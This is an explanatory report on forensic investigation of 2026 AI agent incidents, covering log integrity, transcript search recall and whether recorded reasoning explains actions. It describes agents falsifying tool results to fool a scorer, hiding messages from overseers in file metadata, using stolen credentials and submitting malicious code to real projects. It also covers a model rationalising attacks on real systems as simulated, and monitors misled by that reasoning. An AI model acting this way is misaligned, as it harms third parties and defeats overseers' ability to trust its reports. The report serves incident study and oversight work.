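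A timestamping scheme can fail even when its underlying algorithms are secure. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack on one such scheme, an early method designed by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta note that the security of a later scheme depends on certain hash values remaining reliably available. If an evaluator lodges a log's hash with a company that later deletes the hash, it can no longer be used to show that the log is unaltered.

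Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the places where an operator can record a hash. With a timestamp authority or a transparency log, the parties must agree in advance on whom to trust, which a public blockchain doesn't require. They estimate that recording one hash for every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 for 100,000 events. They also say that two parties who already agree on an auditor may find the other options cheaper and simpler. Most AI evaluations involve such parties, so a developer could send each day's Merkle root to its auditor or to a government institute, which would give much of the benefit for almost no money.

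Someone who takes over the logging system can still rewrite everything since the last lodged hash, and an operator can deliberately lodge hashes late. An action that was never recorded also leaves no break in the chain.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Even with all of these methods, an operator could test one model, record the name of another, and then hash and sign the false log. Secure hardware can prevent this. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its memory. When the environment starts, a chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere check which software is running.

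Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to build a test whose result an outsider can verify:

1. The auditor and the model's developer each check the attestation of a newly started environment.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. Neither sees what the other sent.
3. The environment hashes everything it received and runs the test.
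4. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and data to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

A developer then can't pass off one model's score as another's, and an accidental mix-up would show as well.

The prototype ran a small Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics processor without the protection. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the unprotected graphics processor. At that speed, a transcript of one million tokens would take more than six days, and many of the OpenAI transcripts had several million. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five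 times.

The model had to be compressed to fit in memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The attested score is for the compressed model, so it only approximates the original model's score. Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have published several attacks on this type of hardware.

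The prototype attests one overall score, though an evaluator could have the test code output a hash of the full log too. Agent evaluations pose a more basic problem because an agent's commands run on other machines, and the attestation covers only the software inside the protected environment. It could show that an unmodified harness received a certain reply from a tool, but not whether the reply was accurate.

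### When an unaltered record is false

Hashes, signatures and timestamps can show that a record has not changed since a certain time, but not that it was true when the system wrote it. For example, Wijk and colleagues found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts, or at least 96 of them. In one transcript, a command should have printed a word and then waited, but it immediately returned a different word. The recording system stored the false result exactly as it arrived. The transcript would pass every check in this section if OpenAI had hashed, signed and timestamped it the moment the run ended.

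All the falsified results that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were developing the technique to fool the automated scorer, and their preparations were visible in the transcripts, so a reader can often find the point after which an agent's results are suspect. Even when an agent hid a command, it could not read the command's output without that output appearing in its transcript.

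The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified results entirely. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out. They argue that there is a large gap between these small tests and tampering that leaves no trace, so if agents had progressed to such tampering, some intermediate cases should have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the same error-prone searches would have detected those cases.

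No better hash function would help here, but the target machine's own log of the commands it received might.

### The investigators' other integrity checks

OpenAI formally stated that the transcripts were unredacted but gave no cryptographic proof. Wijk and colleagues noticed no evidence of redaction, which supports the statement somewhat, but a careful deletion might leave no trace. If OpenAI had given hashes of the transcripts to an outside party when the runs ended, the investigators could have checked the statement themselves.

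The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between by assuming that each step took equally long. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, however, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without them.

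They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen a clock, and the readings were right to within seconds. The estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample for more than a thousand very long transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues expect that some times are still wrong by hours. Errors of this size would not affect their account of how the attack developed from day to day, but a claim that one agent acted a few minutes before another would need the exact times.

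OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, the agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package registry, where the board was, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. In the available transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to change messages but never succeed, and they considered it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. They could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from July 19. A hash of the copy would reveal only changes made from July 20 onwards. If hashes of the board had been stored outside OpenAI every hour from July 8, the investigators could have detected changes to the messages those hashes covered.

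### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a written history of who has held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Courts have their own rules on authentication, but an evaluator needs this history even for an internal review. The OpenAI investigation gives a good idea of what the history should contain.

| What to document | Example from the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Which system wrote the record, and whether the tested model could reach it | Agents could edit the logs in their containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately |
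| Who copied the record, when and how | OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights |
| The hash of the original file, when someone computed it, and where else it is lodged | A hash from July 20 could protect the copy of the board but not the earlier messages |
| How someone selected the material, and what the selection left out | The investigators received the 1.2 million board entries that began with the agents' message prefix, out of about 20 million |
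| Every transfer, and every change of format or content | The times of individual actions are the investigators' estimates, and their published report paraphrases some of the agents' reasoning |
| Known faults and gaps | Agents falsified some tool results, and container resets removed small parts of many transcripts |

The evaluator should start this record when the run ends, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August. A hash computed then can't show whether anyone changed the transcript in the previous seven months, but a hash lodged with an outside party in January could.

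## How do investigators find the relevant runs, and how do they know what they missed?

Investigators have to find a transcript before hashes and custody records can protect it as evidence. Large AI developers store millions of transcripts, too many for any staff to read, so investigators narrow them down in stages.

| Stage | What the investigator does | How a relevant run can drop out |
|---|---|---|
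| Define the population | Lists every run in which the event could have happened | The list omits the run, or nobody kept its log |
| Filter cheaply | Searches the text for words, addresses or error messages | The event left none of those traces in the text |
| Review with a model | Has a language model read what remains and flag suspicious runs | The model misreads the run or accepts the agent's account of it |
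| Read by hand | Checks the flagged runs | The reader runs short of time or context |
| Estimate the misses | Tests the earlier stages on known cases, or samples what they rejected | The known cases are easier to find than the unknown ones |

A run that drops out at one stage never reaches the next, so the losses compound. Suppose the population includes 95% of the relevant runs, and the next three stages keep 95%, 90% and 95% of those that reach them. The whole search then finds only 77% of the relevant runs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), even though each stage keeps at least 90%.

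### Deciding what to look for

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that draws on practice at UK AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among others. The analyst states the purpose, collects the logs in a database, reads some of them, and then turns the broad question into specific signals to look for. The analyst builds a scanner only after these steps. A scanner is any automated method for detecting a pattern, from a plain text search to a language model with instructions.

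Their example shows why reading comes first. Models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges, and when the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they saw agents refusing steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They then wrote a scanner for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways and the wording changes between model generations. A word list drawn from one model's transcripts may therefore work poorly on a later model's.

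Investigators need to read successful runs as well as failures, because an agent can pass by cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites transcript work at CAISI that found agents looking up the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs and exploiting bugs in scoring code. Dubois and colleagues suggest opening successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, as well as runs that hit a limit or produced tool errors.

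Recorded failures can also make agents look less capable than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* presents a case study of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test with simulated users. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate by nearly 50% how often agents succeed on all five attempts at a task.

The purpose of a search determines which mistakes matter most. For a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, an investigator may need only a few confirmed cases. The investigator can then easily dismiss false alarms by hand, so *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends designing the search to miss as little as possible.

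Investigators estimating how common a behaviour is must also consider false alarms and how they define the behaviour. Using a classifier, Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in tampering with transcripts among at least 20% of the agents in the OpenAI incident. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also counted some other tampering with the scorer, and came to around 50%. Either figure could be right under its own definition, so readers need that definition to interpret it.

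Removing incomplete runs is routine, but it is risky in an incident search. Dubois and colleagues remove them from their database, which makes sense for checking scores, and they say that such choices depend on the goal. An incident investigator should open the incomplete runs early. In the OpenAI case, one transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a tool result, and Wijk and colleagues think the agent probably crashed its own environment. A filter for completed runs could have removed that transcript.

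### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's July review covered the 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only when it scanned that set in August.

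This error came at the first stage, and even the most careful reading of the 141,006 runs could not have corrected it. The population was unusually hard to define because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the misconfiguration, so they had no reliable list of the runs that could reach the internet. Network logs could have helped produce one, since they record outgoing connections even when people are wrong about the configuration. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

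Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, from training environments, and from subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which leaves open how many milder ones there were.

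Because the search was so broad, Anthropic is much less likely to have overlooked a whole evaluation again. The weakest point is now probably the first-stage filter, which can find an address only if the transcript contains one. It would have discarded the worked trace of the lost access code, because its harness log showed no outside contact. The known incidents were easier to find because the models spent hours dealing with outside sites.

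Anthropic already knew of all four cases when it began its wider search of 481 million transcripts. The search is valuable for what it indicates about further incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly says that finding the four cases required this search. Its claim that almost no other developer could run a search of this size is better supported.

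### How much is left to read by hand

Suppose the model reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This rate is hypothetical and would be good for a language model doing this work.

`9,200,000 × 0.001 = 9,200 false alarms`

Reading these at 15 minutes each would take 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Fifteen minutes is optimistic, because the incident runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the transcript of the Mythos 5 run contains 1,881 actions. If the model also flagged all seven incident runs, the reader would open about 1,300 harmless transcripts for each incident, and could easily start dismissing transcripts too quickly.

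Without the address filter, the same error rate across 481 million transcripts would produce 481,000 false alarms, which would take more than 60 years to read. So a search on this scale needs a filter that takes little compute, even though the filter will miss some relevant runs.

A second review by a model could shorten the reading. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms, 920 would remain, which would take 230 hours to read. But if it also dismissed 10% of the real incidents found by the search, a search that had found 90% of all real incidents would be left with 81%.

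Ranking avoids some of this loss. Wijk and colleagues had a model rate each flagged passage from 1 to 5 for importance. AI analysts then read the highest-rated passages and random samples of the others. The random samples can reveal whether important passages were rated too low.

Reviewing transcripts in depth is expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 in computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI transcripts were extremely long and the credits paid for many different analyses. Still, Anthropic's second stage was almost certainly much shallower than METR's work.

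### The reliability of AI analysts

AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading in the METR investigation and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues report several errors in this work. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.

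Investigators can catch an invented difference by going back to the transcripts. Missing data is harder to catch because the analyst's report contains nothing about it to check. The investigators spot-checked as much as they could, but most of the passages they read had been chosen by the AI analysts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board. The second analyst was the same kind of model as the first and made the account worse,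 so agreement between two such analysts is weak evidence that either is right.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any. An investigator can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, if the company that owns the transcripts allows it.

Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on known incidents. In the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated the run as one. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

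Reviewers sometimes need to see the reasoning to catch harm. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning, and the commands and results alone triggered nothing. An investigator therefore does better to run the review both with and without the reasoning and open any transcript that either version flags, although this produces more false alarms. The monitor is separate from the system used to search the 9.2 million transcripts, but that search also relied on Claude's judgement, so the same two tests would be worth running on it.

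AI review can still be useful despite these limits. Wijk and colleagues say that a comparable investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it. Dubois and colleagues report that model-based scanners show promise for detecting explicit signs of cheating, but less for subtle ones, and that they work best with human validation. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between two conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader, since a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

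Overlapping searches can also reveal what a single search missed. METR searched for agents communicating outside the main message board, but this search missed a channel in which agents hid messages in the property fields of stored files. METR found the channel through a different search, for agents trying to edit or delete messages.

### Estimating what a search missed

A search's recall is the share of relevant runs it finds. Investigators can estimate recall by planting known cases among the transcripts before the first stage, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many remain after the last stage. If a search finds 45 of 50 planted cases, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. If the same search finds nine real incidents, the best estimate of the total is 9 / 0.9 = 10, so it probably missed about one.

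Anthropic's four known incidents served as test cases for the wider search, which found all of them. But four is a very small sample. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time, because 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence, the result rules out only a recall below about 47%.

The test was also not blind. Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, so it may have built one that suits them. The result is decent evidence that the search can find long and conspicuous break-ins, but it provides little evidence about quieter ones. In general, planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of event that someone thought to plant.

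An investigator can also take a random sample of the rejected transcripts and read them. Suppose a proportion p of the rejects are relevant. The chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set that chance to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

`n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3`

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

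`p ≈ 3/n`

If 3,000 randomly chosen rejected runs contain no incident, the investigator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all rejected runs contain one. This assumes that whoever reads the sample would recognise an incident.

Anthropic's first stage discarded about 471.8 million transcripts, so an upper bound of 0.1% on the share containing incidents still allows for about 472,000 missed transcripts. To show by random sampling that at most ten incidents remained, Anthropic would have to read about 142 million of the discarded transcripts and find no incidents. Random sampling works well for common problems such as refusals or broken tools, but it can't rule out a handful of break-ins among hundreds of millions of runs.

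Random sampling is more useful if the investigator first picks out a small group of runs with a higher risk of incidents. For example, suppose the group is 2,000 rejected runs from one partner's hacking tests. If the investigator reads 600 of them at random and finds no incident, the upper limit for the proportion with incidents would be 0.5%, or ten runs in the group. To detect rarer incidents, the investigator needs a second record of the same events.

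### METR's coverage check

In the OpenAI case, the agents' message board was such a record, because it existed separately from their transcripts. Anyone with both could pick a message and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and a missing transcript would mean the collection was incomplete.

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for indicators of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities the agents used. The investigators sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators found the senders of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised the number to six.

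OpenAI then repeated the test on 2,000 messages. Around 300 were very clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of these to authors in the set. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, so the investigators had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity. The missing activity was probably not a random sample, since the selection favoured agents that had taken conspicuous steps.

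For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's storage location followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the earlier set, which overlapped with this one, gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

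The second filter was better because an agent could hardly use the board without that location appearing in its transcript, whereas it could easily help with the attack without mentioning any intrusion indicators. Where possible, a filter should look for something that the event cannot happen without.

Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 new messages, leaving out file transfers. An AI analyst traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. It traced another six to an agent in the set, though not to the action, and could not trace the last one to anyone. (The appendix's more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because a message sent by a background script appears in two categories.)

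The investigators say that well over 95% of the board's activity came from agents in the collection. This fits their sample, in which they traced 99 of 100 messages. But with one miss in 100, the true share of untraced messages could plausibly be as high as about 4.7%, so the sample alone supports "at least 95%" and not much more.

The investigators estimate that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of that activity. For a sample result of 93 out of 100, sampling error gives a range of about 86% to 97%.

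Part of the difference comes from transcripts that end too early. In three cases, the message appeared on the board between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after the posting agent's transcript stopped. Another part comes from container resets, which returned an agent and its environment to an earlier state and removed the recent activity from the agent's transcript, but left its messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from such a lost period, both from the same agent, which had noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

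The investigators also estimated the loss from resets without using the board. They calculated a loss of 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents first encountered the board, then lowered the estimate to 3–4% of activity because they believed the method overestimated the loss. OpenAI redacted the reasons for that belief, so outsiders can't check the reduction. The lower figure is consistent with the message test.

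This is the best published evidence on completeness in any of the 2026 incidents, but it has limits. Both the test and the filter depend on the board, so they would miss an agent that helped the attack only through another channel. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through its package registry, and agents also exchanged some files through outside services. Sampling by message gives more weight to agents that posted often. An AI analyst did the tracing, and any message it matched to the wrong agent would make the collection look more complete than it was.

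Anthropic could run a similar test on its wider search if it has the network logs. It would randomly sample outgoing connections from its evaluation machines, identify the run that made each one, and check whether that run was among the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the filter. The test would cover the runs the filter was most likely to miss, those that reached the internet without leaving an address in the transcript.

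### Why three incidents in 141,006 runs is not a failure rate

Anthropic's first two published figures work out to one incident per 47,000 runs. Most of those runs may not have offered a comparable chance to attack a real system, for the reasons given in the discussion of attribution. Anthropic's search method creates further problems with this rate.

The number of incidents is a minimum because it includes only those the search found, and the discovery of a fourth incident soon showed that the first search had been incomplete. It also counts incidents, while the other number counts runs. Counting runs for both would not fix this, because the four Opus 4.7 runs share a prompt, a model and a faulty setup, so they aren't four independent observations.

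The number of runs depends on where the investigators looked. After the wider search, the same division gives four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 without any improvement in the models' behavior, because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, many from settings with little opportunity for this kind of incident. Some of the added transcripts were logs of subagents, so a single run could appear more than once.

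To get a usable rate, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of comparable chances to attack instead. Opus 4.7's four attacks would be a rate of 10% if it had 40 such chances and 100% if it had only four, and both are consistent with the total of 141,006 runs.

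## Does the recorded reasoning show why the model acted?

Investigators can use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, as evidence of why it acted, but they need to check it against other evidence first. It is often candid, and it may be the only record of what led to an action.

### How researchers test stated reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. In a common test, the researcher asks a question once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, according to the summary in *Legibility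 is Not Interpretability* (2026). Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, according to the review *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

Other researchers edit the reasoning by inserting a mistake or rewording a step. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites a finding that only narrow stretches of the reasoning tend to influence the answer, even when the rest looks relevant. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model can keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation found cases where the model wrote plausible steps towards an answer that it had computed a different way.

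*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns the idea into two conditions, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency means that the chain of thought contains the information needed to reach the answer. Necessity means that the model actually uses the chain of thought, so that the prompt influences the answer only through it. A justification made up afterwards can meet the sufficiency condition and fail the necessity condition, and reading a transcript can at best confirm sufficiency.

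These results don't justify discounting all recorded reasoning to the same degree. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness in hint tests from faithfulness in general, and describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) note that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. In a long hacking task, the model needs its written plans. Claude Mythos 5 could hardly have got from PyPI's registration page through email providers and phone numbers, over more than a thousand actions, without writing down what it was trying to do. But it could have continued with a wrong or insincere view of whether PyPI was real. An investigator therefore has more reason to trust what a model writes about its next step than what it writes about why that step is acceptable.

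How far recorded reasoning can be trusted also depends on how the developer trained the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much training pressure, the agent kept cheating but learned to hide its intent in the chain of thought. A transcript from a model trained that way could look innocent even if the model had cheated. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which makes the reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts somewhat more credible.

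### Why Anthropic revised its account of Mythos 5

In its July account, Anthropic took the model's view of its surroundings at face value, writing that Mythos 5 "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation. The model did argue this in the transcript. It first noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the sites' genuine security certificates and because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

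The prompt had ruled out internet access, so an honest mistake was a reasonable first hypothesis, but much of Anthropic's July case for an operational failure depended on that hypothesis.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) reports the tests that led the company to withdraw its claims about what the model believed. The company now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and its behaviour as reckless. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

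#### The same evidence out of context

The researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the other 27%. (Three out of 1,881 actions would be 0.2%, so these percentages must refer to a smaller set of roughly 270.)

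Mythos 5 could therefore recognise signs of the real internet. It is harder to say whether it should have recognised them during the run. The separate instances were answering a direct question, whereas the model in the run was commenting unprompted while it worked. They also lacked the preceding context, which included a statement that there was no internet access. That statement is a legitimate reason to read the same output differently.

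A rough calculation shows how far that excuse stretches. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is five times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the probability that the system is real is still only about 5%:

`5 / (99 + 5) ≈ 0.05`

After three it is 56%, and after five it is 97%:

`5³ / (99 + 5³) ≈ 0.56`

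`5⁵ / (99 + 5⁵) ≈ 0.97`

The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the outputs as independent. Someone who takes seriously the idea of a perfect replica of the internet can use it to explain away all the outputs. That would be a reason to test the idea, but Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests after it reached the real internet. The internal research model did run such tests and still concluded that it was in a replica.

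#### Questions inserted into the transcript

The researchers also cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled new answers. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% around action 1,690.

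The jump came just after a compaction, which condenses the earlier transcript so that the model can continue within its limited working memory. Compaction gives the model no new evidence about the outside world. A plausible explanation is that hundreds of pages of the model's own text about a simulation had kept its answer from changing, and the summary reduced their influence. However, an earlier compaction preceded a fall, so the effect isn't always in the same direction.

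The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, but calling a question private could also change what kind of answer the model infers is expected. The model was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%), but the gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

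Some of the model's answers contradicted each other. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of the cases where the model had acknowledged some chance of harm, it responded to this challenge by insisting that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of them.

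Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That conclusion follows if the model had a settled belief. But the model may have produced a new estimate to suit each question, in which case neither answer is good evidence about the original run.

#### Edited transcripts

*Position* (2026) describes a more direct way to test a stated reason. The method changes the factors presented as decisive in a chain of thought and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Anthropic ran a similar test by resampling, which means restarting the model from a point in the recorded transcript. The researchers edited the evidence shown to the model and compared what it wrote and did with the unedited version. They did this for three of the incidents, and the results differ a lot between models.

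| Model and stated reason | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: the real company is part of the exercise | Add a domain record showing a business that is years old | Actions against the real site stay about the same (69% to 67%) |
| Opus 4.7 | Add a notice from the site that access is not permitted | Actions fall to 23%, nearly all of them read-only |
| Opus 4.7 | Add a forceful note to the model that access is prohibited | Actions fall to 0% |
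| Internal research model: the hosts are simulated | Replace the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopping within ten steps falls from 5.5% to 0% |
| Internal research model | Begin its reasoning with a statement that the situation is real | Stopping rises to 100% |
| Mythos 5: PyPI is simulated | Add signs at action 67 that the system is real | Reasoning that the target may be real rises from 11% to 88%, but actions outside the sandbox stay at about 45% |
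| Mythos 5 | Add a line stating that the host is live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fall to 0%, though 22% of the attempts look for a simulated way to upload |

Opus 4.7's stated reason is the best supported. It wrote that the company was real and treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real did not change what the model did, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised changed it a lot. The stated reason therefore seems to have influenced the model's actions, even though it was a bad reason and the model had barely examined it.

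Signs that the system was real changed Mythos 5's reasoning far more than its actions. In one edited run, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, "proceeding regardless". This counts against the July account, in which the model attacked because it took the target for a simulation. But the model's reasoning about simulations still had some bearing on its actions, because an unambiguous statement that the host was real stopped the original plan. The two results fit a model that would attack unless it was certain of doing harm, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake or a deliberate lie.

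A second incident is harder to reconcile with that stopping point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports UK AISI's finding that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged the risk of harm when asked. Telling this model the truth therefore doesn't reliably stop it, and the 0% result for the PyPI upload may depend on the line used or the situation.

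A further test found an influence that doesn't appear in the model's recorded reasoning. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity created momentum to continue. Reading the reasoning could not have measured this effect, because models don't usually give having already started as a reason for continuing.

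These experiments have weaknesses. A Claude model simulated the tool outputs in the longer replays, and each replay began with a history that already contained steps towards the attack. Other language models judged most of the results, so the changes in the table are more reliable than the individual percentages.

### Interpretability as supporting evidence

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in Mythos 5's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The company used two interpretability tools. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of explanation. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

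The T-lens showed elevated representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The autoencoder produced some version of "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the autoencoder's explanation described a real one.

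The second output is another system's description of the model's private thoughts rather than a direct record of them, and Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be made up. The T-lens gives only a score for a single word. The agreement between the two tools is stronger evidence than either result alone, though the T-lens difference is small.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) where Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Some of the explanations described the model as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so that description may only summarise the visible text.

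For the internal research model, the researchers found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped. This is a useful control, but its strength depends on how many answers there were in which the model stopped. If they were only the other 15 answers to the same question, a signal that appears in about 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 nearly half the time (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48).

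Anthropic doesn't treat any of this as decisive. It says it trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason to prefer a method, but the July account shows that a familiar method can still go wrong. Interpretability results can support a conclusion that the edited transcripts already favour, but on present evidence these results shouldn't be the main basis for saying that a model secretly knew something.

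### Open admissions in the Hugging Face attack

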